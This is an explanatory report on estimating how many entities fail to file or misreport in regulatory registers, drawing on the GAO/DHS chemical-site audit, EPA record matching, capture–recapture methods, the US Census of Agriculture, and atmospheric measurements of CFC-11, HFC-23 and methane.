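| Result of the notification | Sites |
|---|---|
| Had already filed | 1,571 |
| Claimed the rule did not apply to them | 361 |
| Closed, below the threshold, no reply, or other reasons | 374 |
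| Had to file | 1,056 |

Nearly half the apparent nonfilers had in fact filed. DHS officials explained that the two agencies recorded different details, so staff had to compare the lists by hand in spreadsheets and missed many matches. Using the raw result as an estimate of nonfiling would have overstated it about threefold.

The match still found more than 1,000 real nonfilers, and there were probably others. Of the 374 sites in the third row, 67 said they intended to file and 61 never replied. DHS had also asked all 50 states for their lists of chemical sites, but only 14 responded.

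DHS classed only 24 of the 1,056 nonfilers as high-risk, or 2.3%, compared with about 8% of all the sites that had filed since 2007. It was still assessing another 44, but even if all of those were high-risk, the share would be 6.4%.

### Misstated hazard distances on the same register

GAO also tested the accuracy of the DHS filings, so its audit is a rare chance to compare nonfiling and misreporting in one register. Sites with toxic chemicals had to report how far away a toxic cloud could cause serious injury or death. GAO drew 475 filings at random from 36,811 and found 91 from sites with enough of a toxic chemical to pose this threat. It then used the chemical, the quantity and the terrain to recalculate the distance for each of the 91.

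GAO estimated that 4,173 of 7,749 such sites (54%) had misstated the distance. Its published figure of at least 44% is lower because it uses the low end of the confidence intervals. About 2,400 sites had understated the distance. One site with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia had reported 0.9 miles when the correct distance was at least 2.4 miles.

Many of these errors may have been honest. EPA had a similar requirement and used the same online calculator, but it let sites count walls and dikes that would contain a spill. DHS did not, because it was assessing deliberate attacks. DHS also checked the distance only at sites it had already classed as high-risk, so a site that understated its distance could avoid the check by appearing safe. Anderson (2019) testified to the Senate that DHS had since acted on GAO's recommendations.

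Misreporting affected about four times as many sites as the nonfiling that the match found, but the audit doesn't establish whether DHS missed more high-risk sites because of misreporting or nonfiling. When DHS reran its risk assessment for GAO's sample, it found one high-risk site that it might have misclassified because of a wrong distance. Scaling up from that one case gives an estimate of 85 high-risk sites, with a confidence interval from 2 to 543. The match found 24 high-risk nonfilers, but that is a minimum because it covers only nonfilers that appeared in EPA's data.

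### When a match finds almost no nonfilers

EPA's Risk Management Program requires a site to file a safety plan if it holds more than a set amount of a dangerous chemical in a single process. Many of the same chemicals are in the Toxics Release Inventory, where sites report the largest amount they had on hand during the year. A site that reports a large stock to the inventory but has no safety plan on file looks like a nonfiler.

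EPA used this comparison to flag 563 sites across the country. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Analysis of Toxics Release Inventory Data Identifies Few Noncompliant Facilities* (2017), EPA's regional offices had confirmed four of them, less than 1%, as nonfilers, but several regions had not finished checking and one had no results. In an earlier count of sites that four regions had already investigated, four out of 141, or about 3%, were nonfilers.

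Earlier attempts had gone no better. In 2009 the inspector general's office flagged 39 sites, and none of them was required to file. The EPA region that includes Texas then ran the comparison itself and flagged more than 250. Staff cleared 172 using information they already had and wrote to the other 78. Of those, 77 showed that the rule did not cover them.

The main reason was that the two programs measure different things. The inventory records the total on the whole site, while a safety plan depends on the amount in one process, so a site with several small stores can appear to exceed the threshold when no single process does. The safety rule covers hydrochloric acid only at concentrations of 37% or more, but the inventory includes weaker solutions. Refineries sometimes file a plan for a "flammable mixture" without naming each chemical in it, so they look like nonfilers for those chemicals.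 Some sites had also reported their emissions to the inventory as stock, so errors in the independent list created false nonfilers in the register.

The yield of a match is the share of flagged sites that prove to be nonfilers. It does not measure coverage. If EPA had screened out weak acids before making its list, it would have flagged fewer sites and found the same four nonfilers, so the yield would have risen with no change in compliance.

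Calculating coverage requires knowing how many sites on the independent list had to file. If 2,000 sites in the inventory needed a safety plan and four had none, coverage among them would be 99.8%. If only 100 needed one, the same four missing plans would mean coverage of 96%.

A low yield is good evidence about how to spend an inspection budget. Checking a flagged site can require letters, a formal demand for information or a visit, and EPA argued that this work took staff away from inspecting sites it already knew to be dangerous. The results also suggest that few sites in the inventory were ignoring the safety rule, at least in the regions that had finished checking.

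They don't show that nonfiling was rare among other sites. A company that reports to the inventory already knows about EPA's rules and has the staff to complete its forms, so it is probably less likely than most to neglect a related duty. The yield could be close to zero even if hundreds of companies filed nothing with EPA.

The choice of list can also change the yield. EPA made the opposite comparison, using safety plans to look for sites missing from the inventory in 2011 to 2015, and about 4% of the apparent nonfilers were actual nonfilers. EPA staff reported more success with other sources, such as the agency's national inventory of air emissions.

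Poor records can leave a match unresolved. The EPA Office of Inspector General also looked for sites that released chemicals into rivers and lakes without a permit. It concentrated on the largest, which accounted for 99% of the discharges from apparent nonfilers. It found permits for some but could not resolve the rest because the data lacked specific addresses.

While the review was under way, EPA adopted a cheaper approach that the inspector general's office had suggested. Its filing software for the inventory now warns companies when the amount they enter is large enough that they may need a safety plan. This saves EPA from having to track those companies down later, but companies that file nothing never see the warning.

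## Estimating entities that appear on no list

Capture–recapture estimates how many entities are on neither the register nor an independent list, based on how much the two overlap. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a quarter of a later catch is marked, they infer that the first catch took about a quarter of the fish in the lake. For a register, the filings are the first catch and a separate survey is the second.

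### From the overlap to a total

Suppose a register lists 800 facilities, a separate survey finds 300, and 200 are on both. The register then includes two-thirds of the facilities that the survey found. If it also includes two-thirds of the facilities that the survey didn't find, 800 is two-thirds of the total, and the total is 1,200. In symbols,

N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of entities on both. Together the lists name 900 different facilities, which leaves 300 on neither. The survey alone revealed 100 nonfilers, so the estimate raises their number to 400.

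The formula tends to give too high an answer when the overlap is small. If a register has 40 facilities, a survey finds 15 and two are on both, the estimate is 300. One more match would have made it 200, but one fewer would have made it 600, and with no matches the formula gives no answer at all. The Chapman correction reduces this bias:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

It gives 218 in the small example and 1,199 in the large one, where it hardly matters.

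Chance also affects the overlap in the large example. Under the variance formula in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (Račinskij, 2020), the estimate of 1,200 has a standard error of about 42 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1,117 to 1,283. That interval assumes that the method's other assumptions hold, and if they fail, the error can be far larger.

### Which way each failed assumption biases the estimate

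The method assumes that the population stays fixed between the two lists. If facilities only close or only open in that time, the estimate is still right for one of the two dates. If some close and others open, it is too high. Suppose a tenth of the 1,200 facilities close at random after the register's deadline and the same number open. A survey that finds a quarter of those now operating finds 300, but only 180 of them are on the register, and the estimate rises to 1,333. This error can be avoided if both lists describe the same date.

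The analyst must also link records across the lists correctly. A missed link makes the overlap look smaller and the estimate too high, while a false link does the reverse. If the analyst misses 10 of the 200 true links, the estimated total rises from 1,200 to 1,263, or about 5%. But the estimated number on neither list, which is the figure the analyst wants, rises from 300 to 353, or about 18%.

False entries usually make the estimate too high. If the survey also wrongly lists 30 warehouses as regulated facilities, none of them will be on the register, and the estimate becomes 1,320. A duplicate that the analyst fails to remove has the same effect.

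The simple formula also assumes either that every entity has the same chance of appearing on one of the two lists, or that an entity's chance of appearing on one list is unrelated to its chance of appearing on the other. The usual problem is that large entities are more likely to be on both. Suppose there are 600 large facilities and 600 small ones. The register includes 80% of the large ones and 20% of the small ones, and the survey finds 40% and 10%. The register then has 600 entries, the survey has 300, and 204 are on both, so the estimate is 882 instead of 1,200. Estimating the two sizes separately gives 600 for each and removes the error. This works only for differences that the analyst can see, such as size or location, and not for an owner's wish to stay hidden, which neither list records.

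Finally, the lists must be independent, so that being on one doesn't change an entity's chance of being on the other. Chatterjee and Mukherjee (2014), in *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System*, distinguish two ways this condition can fail. The people making the lists may share information, as when surveyors use the register to plan their visits. Or the entities may react, as when a facility registers because a surveyor visited. Both examples increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The most common failure, in which an entity that avoids one list also avoids the other, has the same effect. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) describes this kind of dependence as frequent in public health and demography.

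### Correcting for linkage errors

Linkage error is the easiest of these problems to measure. Račinskij's method corrects the overlap using a hand check of a random sample, like the one in the previous section. Suppose the computer found 190 matches, and staff rematch 160 of the 800 registered facilities and find two missed links and no false ones. Scaling up by five gives 10 missed links, so the corrected overlap is 200 and the estimate returns to 1,200. The analyst subtracts any false links.

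In one of Račinskij's simulations, the linkage missed 5% of true links and made a few false ones, and the uncorrected estimate was 4.5% too high. Rematching a fifth of one list reduced the bias to less than 0.1%. But the corrected estimate was less precise, because the correction scales up a small sample of errors. Its standard error was about 1.8% of the total, compared with 0.5% under perfect linkage.

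Rematching by hand is expensive, so Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024), in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, instead infer the error rates from how many links each record has. If the lists contain no duplicates, a record has at most one true counterpart, so a record with three links must have at least two false ones. Their model requires the program to judge each pair of records separately, so it doesn't work if the program allows each record only one link.

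Another method estimates the population without deciding which individual records match. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (Račinskij, Smith and van der Heijden, 2019) estimates what fraction of all possible pairs of records are true matches, and shows that the population is 1 divided by that fraction. In the example, 200 of the 240,000 possible pairs (800 × 300) are true matches, or one in 1,200, so the estimate is 1,200. The method is less accurate than the usual formula when linkage is perfect, but becomes the better choice as linkage errors increase. It assumes, for example, that a typing error in the name doesn't make an error in the address more likely.

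All three corrections leave the other assumptions in place. With perfect linkage, two lists that aren't independent still give the wrong total.

### Measuring dependence with an odds ratio

The odds ratio θ measures how strongly the two lists depend on each other. It enters the estimate directly:

entities on neither list = θ × (register only) × (survey only) / (both)

In the example, 600 facilities are only on the register, 100 are only in the survey and 200 are on both. If the lists are independent, θ is 1 and the formula gives 300 facilities on neither list. If θ is 3, it gives 900.

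A value for θ is easier to judge when it is written as two detection rates. The survey found 200 of the 800 registered facilities, or 25%. If detection is independent of registration, it also found 25% of the unregistered ones.

| θ | Share of unregistered facilities that the survey found | On neither list | Total | Register's count coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 150 | 1,050 | 76% |
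| 1 | 25% | 300 | 1,200 | 67% |
| 2 | 14% | 600 | 1,500 | 53% |
| 3 | 10% | 900 | 1,800 | 44% |
| 5 | 6% | 1,500 | 2,400 | 33% |

An analyst can then ask whether the survey was as good at finding unregistered facilities as registered ones. If it was less than half as good, the register probably misses more facilities than it lists. An analyst who can defend only a range for θ should report a range for the total, such as 1,200 to 1,800 for θ between 1 and 3. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) extends this approach to several lists, where limits on θ for any one pair of lists narrow the range.

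Values of θ well above 3 are plausible. In the previous section's example of 1,000 sites, the independent list included 84% of the filers but only 40% of the nonfilers, so θ was about 8. Capture–recapture with θ = 1 would have estimated that seven sites were on neither list, but there were actually 60.

The data from two lists are not enough to estimate θ. They supply three counts: the entities on both lists, only on the first and only on the second. Even under independence there are three unknowns, the total and the share that each list includes, so the data cannot also determine a fourth. Every row of the table fits the counts of 600, 100 and 200 exactly. According to *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021), the observed lists provide no information about the share they miss unless the analyst adds an assumption. Longer lists narrow the confidence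 interval around the estimate that the assumption produces, but they don't help determine θ.

### Evidence that dependence matters

The US census provides one of the best checks on capture–recapture. After each census, the Census Bureau surveys a sample of areas and uses the method to estimate how many people the census missed. It also calculates the population without using the census or the survey, from births, deaths, Medicare enrollments and estimates of immigration.

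*The future of census coverage surveys* (Wachter 2008) compares the demographic and capture–recapture estimates of the net undercount in the 1990 census. The demographic estimate was 4.7 million people. The capture–recapture estimate was first 5.3 million, but about 3.6 million of that came from errors in processing the survey, including matching errors. Removing them lowered the estimate to 1.7 million, which leaves 3.0 million people whom both the census and the survey missed, beyond those the formula allows for. The first capture–recapture estimate was close to the demographic one only because the processing errors offset most of this omission.

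The Census Bureau had already made separate estimates for different groups, and Wachter concludes that this removed only a modest part of the dependence. He estimates that 5.6% of African-American men were missing from both sources, but only 1.0% of African-American women. The demographic figures also have errors, especially for immigration, so the 3.0 million is approximate.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Employers in Poland must notify public employment offices of their vacancies, but many don't and face no legal consequences. Beręsewicz, Cherniaiev and Pater (2021), in *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data*, linked the offices' records with a commercial job board. For the first quarter of 2018, the official records included 12,118 employers and the job board 8,055, but only 634 were on both. The simple formula gives 153,960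 employers with vacancies, while an official survey put the number at 54,655.

The job board charges a fee and specializes in skilled jobs, so most employers used one service or the other rather than both. If the survey is right, θ is about 0.26. Estimating small and large employers separately, the usual remedy for unequal chances, would have given a worse estimate, about 362,000. Beręsewicz and colleagues' own model, which allows for employers choosing one service over the other, gives 73,536. However, they chose how to group employers partly by comparing the results with the survey, so the improvement is weaker evidence for the model than it looks.

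### What a third list adds

With a third list, the analyst can measure θ for some of the entities. Suppose 150 facilities in the running example appear in electricity records. Of these, 60 are in both the register and the survey, 60 only in the register, 10 only in the survey and 20 in neither. All four numbers are known, so θ among these facilities is 60 × 20 / (60 × 10), or 2.

Of the remaining facilities on the first two lists, 140 are on both, 540 are only on the register and 90 are only in the survey. If θ is 2 for them as well, 694 facilities are on none of the three lists, and the total is 1,614 instead of 1,200. The analyst can now allow for dependence between the register and the survey, but must assume that it is equally strong among facilities inside and outside the electricity records. If some facilities generate their own power to avoid all three lists, that assumption fails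 and the estimate is again too low.

More lists make the assumption harder to judge. With four lists, it concerns ratios of odds ratios, and few people could say whether those are likely to be equal. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) proposes letting the relevant measure vary up to a stated limit and reporting how much the estimate changes, which is the same test as varying θ with two lists.

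*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows how much this choice can matter. It reanalyzes four lists that together named 4,400 civilian casualties of the 1999 Kosovo war. The usual four-list assumption gives an estimate of 16,941 casualties, with a 95% confidence interval of 5,304 to 28,579. Assuming instead that two of the lists, both drawn from interviews with refugees, are independent gives 9,691. That estimate is the product of the two lists' sizes, 1,528 and 685, divided by the 108 names on both.

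They prefer the lower figure because the two groups of interviewers covered similar areas and made no open effort to seek out or avoid each other's witnesses. But one group chose some areas because of earlier reports of abuses, which could have increased the overlap. Raising θ from 1 to about 1.4 increases the estimate from 9,691 to 12,942. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that analysts who can't justify any assumption for their lists should not publish an estimate.

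The British government took a different view and used the method to estimate that there were 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery. It published the estimate, which was based on six lists, as part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. Silverman, who made the estimate, found in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) cites a critique of the estimate's reliability, a response and a reply.

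### Farms missing from the US Census of Agriculture

The US Census of Agriculture, which farms are legally required to answer, is a large and well-documented use of capture–recapture. The National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS) counts as a farm any place that sells, or would normally sell, at least $1,000 of agricultural products a year. For the 2022 census, it compiled a mailing list of 2.9 million known and possible farms. Its second source was a land survey in which interviewers visit a random sample of plots across the country each June (14,015 in 2022) and identify every farming operation on each plot.

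NASS's *Census of Agriculture Methodology* describes how the agency matched its survey records to its mailing list. NASS analyzed 40,775 survey records that were not on the list and confirmed 1,913 of them, or about 5%, as farms. It then used the matched and unmatched records to estimate the chance that a farm of each kind was on the list, answered the form and was correctly classified as a farm. A responding farm with a one-in-two chance counts as roughly two farms.

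Three adjustments supplied 44.5% of the final estimate of 1,900,487 farms. The adjustment for farms missing from the list accounted for 15.7% of the total, or about 298,000 farms. The adjustment for farms that didn't respond added 15.4%, and the one for farms and other places that the census had misclassified added 13.4%.

| Farm size | Estimated farms | Share added for farms missing from the list |
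|---|---|---|
| 1–9 acres | 234,592 | 29.7% |
| 10–49 acres | 566,912 | 23.3% |
| 100–139 acres | 138,398 | 10.7% |
| 260–499 acres | 166,600 | 5.5% |
| 1,000–1,999 acres | 76,311 | 2.7% |
| 2,000 acres or more | 83,308 | 1.9% |
| All farms | 1,900,487 | 15.7% |

The missing farms had only 3.0% of the land and 4.2% of sales. They averaged about 90 acres, compared with about 530 for the rest, so r, the relative size of missing entities, was about one-sixth. NASS contacts large or unusual farms individually, and in 2022 it accounted for all 125,697 of them instead of estimating how many it had missed.

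The June survey is nearly independent of the mailing list, because a farm that appears in no directory still occupies land that an interviewer may visit. But NASS must also assume that taking part in June doesn't change a farmer's chance of answering the census. NASS's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2021) acknowledges that two samples can't test this assumption. The estimate is too low if the June visit makes farmers more likely to respond, and too high if it makes them less likely. Farmers who ignore official forms may also turn the interviewer away, which would make the estimate too low.

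The land survey has also had errors. *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013) reports that the survey's farm count for 2007 differed from the census count by more than sampling error could explain. Interviewers had recorded some farms as nonfarms and, less often, nonfarms as farms. NASS had previously assumed that its surveys contained no such errors. For 2022, it sent records with conflicting answers to its field offices for review.

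The published standard error for the number of farms is 1.9%, but NASS assumes that errors it can't measure cancel out. The published total also depends on more than capture–recapture, because NASS averaged its state estimates with those from 2017 to make them steadier, and then adjusted the weights toward known totals for crops and livestock.

### Using the method on deliberate hiders

Most farms missing from the mailing list were small or new, and few had reason to hide from an interviewer. A company that breaks the law by not registering may also avoid surveys. If so, the estimate at θ = 1 is best read as a minimum, provided that the linkage is good and neither list contains false entries. Poor linkage and false entries both push the estimate up, so it can't be treated as a minimum without checking for them.

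The method works for operators who hide deliberately only if the second list relies on something they can't easily conceal or withdraw. A random sample of land is better than a trade directory or permit file, especially if inspectors look for large power connections or cooling equipment. Random selection gives registered and unregistered sites the same chance of being visited, but not the same chance of being recognized, because an operator might disguise a site as an ordinary warehouse. If the disguise always works, the survey never counts the site, and the estimate leaves it out. Adding 300 such sites to the running example would change none of the three counts, so the estimate would still be 1,200.

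Hidden facilities that are discovered later can help set θ. Suppose whistleblowers reveal 50 unregistered facilities, and the earlier survey had found five of them. The survey's detection rate was then 10% for these facilities, compared with 25% for registered ones, which implies a θ of 3. Facilities that whistleblowers expose may be easier to find than those that stay secret, so the true θ could be higher.

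Capture–recapture also works poorly when the population is small. If a register has 20 facilities and a survey finds six, five of them registered, the formula estimates that three facilities are on neither list. If the survey had found one more unregistered facility, the estimate would have been six, and if it had found none, the estimate would have been zero. The method also does not measure the size of the facilities that nobody found. Assuming that they resemble the unregistered ones in the survey could understate their size, because an owner with a very large facility to hide has the most reason to hide it well.

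## Comparing reported emissions with atmospheric measurements

A factory can stay off the register and out of every survey, but any gas it releases still mixes into the air. Researchers can therefore estimate total emissions from atmospheric measurements, subtract what filers reported, and treat the remainder as unreported. The same subtraction works for anything whose total can be measured independently, such as the number of AI chips that manufacturers have supplied.

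The remainder includes emissions from nonfilers, but also emissions that filers understated, emissions that nobody had to report, and measurement error, so it is not an estimate of nonfiling. Separating these causes requires evidence about where the gas comes from and who runs the sites there.

### From a concentration to a tonnage

For a long-lived gas with no natural source, a year's emissions equal the rise in the amount in the air plus the amount that broke down. HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, is a convenient example because it lasts about 230 years. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, give its average concentration in 2023 as 36.8 parts per trillion, up 0.97 from 2022. One part per trillion of HFC-23 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12.4 kt (thousand metric tons), so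 the amount in the air rose by about 12 kt. Roughly 2 kt of the approximately 456 kt in the air broke down, so emissions were about 14 kt. The full calculation, which uses a model that divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes, gives 14.2 ± 0.7 kt.

This figure comes from stations in remote places, where the air is well mixed, so it can't show which country released the gas. To find the source, researchers measure spikes in concentration at stations downwind of industrial regions and use weather data to work out where the polluted air came from. Few regions have such stations.

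### CFC-11: emissions with no declared producer

CFC-11 destroys ozone, and manufacturers once used it widely to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to end production by 2010. Emissions should have kept falling after that, but they could not stop at once because old foam and equipment still held a large stock of the gas, known as the bank, which leaks for decades.

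CFC-11 emissions rose unexpectedly from 2013. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) gives the first estimate, published in 2018, as an average of 67 ± 3 kt a year for 2014 to 2016, which was 13 ± 5 kt a year more than the average for 2002 to 2012. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north.

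Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) then used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan to look for the source. They found that eastern China emitted about 7 ± 4 kt a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. Chipperfield and colleagues calculate that this increase explains 60 ± 40% of the global rise, so the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly all of it. The location of the remaining emissions is unknown. The measurements also could not show which industry was responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

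Locating the emissions also does not prove that anyone broke the ban, because a faster leak from the bank of CFC-11 in existing products, such as old foam, would be lawful. Chipperfield and colleagues judge new production the better explanation, partly because the bank was unlikely to leak fast enough to explain the rise. Another reason is that eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, also rose, from 6.0 ± 1.4 kt a year in 2011 and 2012 to 10 ± 2 kt a year in 2014 to 2017, and later fell back. Old foam releases CFC-11 but should not release carbon tetrachloride.

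In 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, obtained evidence from 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces that they used CFC-11 to make foam. Laboratory tests described in EIA's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* confirmed that foam samples provided by some of the companies contained the gas. Chinese authorities then found illegal production themselves and closed some of the plants.

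These findings established that undeclared production existed, but not how much there was. EIA's *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions* reports that more than 85% of the companies it surveyed confirmed using CFC-11, while the results of Chinese enforcement did not account for the scale of the emissions. The 85% figure can't be used to estimate total production. EIA was looking for users of the gas, so its companies may not represent the industry, and a count of foam makers doesn't give the output of the plants that supplied them.

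Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18 ± 6 kt in 2019, or about a quarter. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the fall, and *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) estimates that the region's emissions returned to about their level before 2013, at 5.0 ± 1.0 kt a year. The quick drop after public exposure is further evidence that the earlier emissions came from new production, because old foam would have kept leaking.

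The total size of the violation is much less certain than its existence. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that unreported production caused 120 to 440 kt of extra emissions from 2012 to 2019. The low figure comes from comparing measured emissions with the earlier trend, and the high one from comparing them with the expected leak from the bank. Most of this nearly fourfold range therefore comes from uncertainty about how much of the emissions was lawful, not from the air measurements.

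Some of the illegal gas also went into new foam and has yet to escape. By 2019 this may have added as much as 112 kt to eastern China's bank of stored gas. The unexplained remainder in 2030 could therefore include gas from plants that closed in 2018. An estimator who ignored the delay would attribute that gas to plants still operating.

### HFC-23: known plants and doubtful reports

The main sources of HFC-23 are known. Plants that make HCFC-22 generate HFC-23 as waste, typically 1% to 4% of their output by weight, and can destroy it by incineration. From 2006 to 2014, plants in developing countries could earn tradable credits for destroying it under a United Nations scheme that verified the amounts. Measured global emissions fell during the early years of the scheme, as expected from the reports.

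After the credits ended, China and India announced their own programs. China reported eliminating 45% of its HFC-23 emissions in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017. In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated from the two countries' reports that global emissions should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017, to 2.4 kt. The atmospheric estimate for 2017 was 12.5 ± 0.7 kt higher than that, and in 2018 emissions reached a record 15.9 ± 0.9 kt.

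Stanley and colleagues offer two explanations. Declared plants may have destroyed less gas than reported, or undeclared plants may have been making HCFC-22 and venting the waste, or both.

The amounts make it more likely that some reported reductions did not happen than that undeclared plants produced the missing 12.5 kt of HFC-23. China and India had together reported reductions of 17.1 kt, and the gap would appear if about three-quarters of those had not happened. Undeclared plants would have had to make more than 310 kt of HCFC-22 a year to produce the missing amount, even if they generated HFC-23 at 4% of output, the top of the usual range. That is a third of the 947 kt that countries reported for the whole world in 2017, and at lower rates the plants would have had to make even more. Hiding so much production of a bulk chemical seems hard.

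The timing also suggests that the gap between reported and measured emissions came from declared plants rather than undeclared ones. According to Montzka and colleagues, reports and measurements agreed well for two decades, then the gap grew from almost nothing in 2014 to about 15 kt within five years. Over the same period, reported destruction and reuse rose by more than 15 kt. If undeclared plants caused the gap, they must have started up just as the declared plants began reporting large reductions, and vented nearly as much gas as the declared plants reported eliminating.

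Some of the destruction did take place, though. If none had, the gap should have been about equal to the destruction that developing countries reported, but from 2015 to 2019 it was on average about 4 kt smaller.

Measured emissions still far exceed reported ones. In its *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), the treaty's technical panel, TEAP, gives reported by-product emissions of 1.0 kt for 2024 and estimates that other known sources add 0.5 to 2.5 kt. Measured emissions were about 14 ± 1 kt. Adam and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* that countries have not destroyed as much of the gas as they reported. But Montzka and colleagues say that atmospheric data can't yet distinguish inaccurate reporting from unexpected sources.

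Eastern China emitted 5.6 ± 0.7 kt in 2023, but China reported 0.9 kt for the whole country. The difference accounts for about 40% of the global gap. Japan, the Koreas, northwestern Europe and Australia together emitted only about 0.5 kt, so the regional measurements do not cover roughly 8 kt of the world's 14.2 kt.

Known sources outside the monitored regions, plus a small contribution from chemical reactions in the air, could explain at most about 4.4 of those 8 kt. This assumes that the countries with no recent regional measurements, including India, Russia and the United States, vented all the HFC-23 they reported generating (1.7 kt, or 7% of the world's total). It also assumes that every other known source was at the top of its range and outside the monitored regions. The remaining amount, nearly 4 kt with an error of about 1 kt, must come from parts of China and other monitored countries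 that the stations don't reach, or from generation that nobody reported. China reported generating 19 kt in 2023, so its declared plants could account for the remainder, but no measurements show that they do.

Suspicious filings can also suggest which plants to inspect. EIA (2025) noted that Argentina, India and Mexico reported generating HFC-23 in 2024 but emitting none. These zeros are doubtful because even plants with the best available equipment release some of the gas. But the three countries generate so little HFC-23 that any unreported emissions there would explain little of the gap between reported and measured emissions.

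### What separates undeclared sources from false reports

For both CFC-11 and HFC-23, the unexplained emissions were large compared with the error in estimating them, and researchers used measurements from a station in South Korea to trace much of them to eastern China. Neither fact shows whether the cause was undeclared plants or false reports by declared ones. No plant had declared any CFC-11 production, so new production could not be explained by a false report from a declared producer. For HFC-23, declared plants generated more than enough gas to account for the unexplained emissions, so false reports could explain them.

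Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report national totals, so an undeclared CFC-11 plant also makes its government's filing false. Its output still counts as nonfiling when cases are classified by plant, which is more useful for inspectors.

Measurements beside a declared plant provide the most direct test. Researchers can release a tracer gas at the site at a known rate, then measure the tracer and HFC-23 downwind. If the air contains twice as much HFC-23 as tracer, the plant is emitting HFC-23 twice as fast as the tracer is released. The University of Bristol's *Pioneering study shows effective regulation and monitoring is key to tackling emissions* describes a study that used a tracer to check emissions from fluorochemical production and found that plants can greatly reduce them. If similar tests covered every declared HCFC-22 plant and confirmed the reports, undeclared sources would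 become the leading explanation for the gap.

Governments have not agreed to collect much more of this evidence. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they encouraged countries to voluntarily share observation-based emissions data, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. They could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations in regions that lack them.

Legal exemptions complicate the comparison further. Reimann and colleagues (2026) explain that the treaty doesn't restrict the production of ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials for other products, though countries must report that production. Leaks from this use can add to measured emissions even if no plant has broken a production ban.

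### The US greenhouse gas program and its threshold

Lawful absences are a larger problem in the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. In most industries, facilities must report only if they emit the equivalent of at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. EPA put the program's coverage at 85% to 90% of national emissions, but that figure includes fuel suppliers, who report the emissions their customers will cause. Facilities that emit the gases themselves report only about half the national total, so the program is much less complete as a register of emitters.

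The official percentage also doesn't measure compliance. Its denominator is EPA's national inventory, which draws on the program's own reports for some industries. If every plant in one of those industries understated its emissions, both the reports and the inventory would be too low, and the percentage might barely change.

Aircraft measurements provide a more independent total for methane. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) covers six regions that produced 52% of US onshore oil and 29% of its gas. Emissions averaged 2.95% of gas production, about three times the rate in the national inventory. In 11 of the 15 surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites caused most of the emissions from wells. Many of these sites may belong to companies that filed reports. For years, operators could calculate much of their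 methane by multiplying the number of pieces of equipment by a standard rate. This method misses faults such as a valve stuck open, so a company could follow the rules and still report far too little.

Williams, Omara and colleagues (2025) estimate that sites emitting less than 100 kg of methane an hour cause about 70% of the US oil and gas industry's onshore methane emissions (*Small emission sources in aggregate disproportionately account for a large majority of total methane emissions from the US oil and gas sector*). A site that emits 100 kg an hour all year releases 876 tons, equivalent to about 24,500 tons of carbon dioxide, which is just below the program's threshold.

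For oil and gas production, the program treats all the wells that one operator has in the same geological basin as a single facility. An operator with 50 small well sites may therefore have to file even though no single site would reach the threshold, so the 70% figure should not be read as the share of methane from sites that are lawfully absent. Because the survey counts individual sites, an analyst has to group them by operator and basin before testing them against the threshold.

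The threshold can also change. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end the duty to report for most industries and to suspend it for most of the oil and gas industry until 2034. Under such a rule, filers could legally stop reporting, and the gap between measured and reported emissions would grow even if emissions did not.

### Splitting a remainder

Before dividing a remainder, the analyst should subtract lawful emissions unrelated to current filers, such as leaks from old foam, and carry the uncertainty forward. Suppose 100 units are left.

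The analyst first locates as much of the amount as possible. A regional station may narrow it to part of a country, while aircraft or instruments on the ground can find single sites. Repeat visits are important because a plant may vent only on some days. Suppose the survey traces 70 of the 100 units to particular sites.

The next step is to link each site to the register, using the same definition of a facility and the same year as the filings. A site that filed adds only the difference between its measured and reported emissions to the remainder. For example, a plant that emitted 60 units and reported 50 adds 10. Suppose these differences total 45 units, and sites that didn't file emitted the other 25.

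The analyst then checks which sites with no filing met the reporting threshold, using a full year's emissions and grouping sites if the rule does. If sites below the threshold emitted 10 of the 25 units, the other 15 came from operators that were required to file but didn't.

The last step is to assign an amount to each cause. The 30 unlocated units are given as a range because any of the causes could account for all of them.

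| Cause | Located | If it also explains all 30 unlocated units |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting by filers | 45 | 75 |
| Nonfiling | 15 | 45 |
| Lawfully below the threshold | 10 | 40 |

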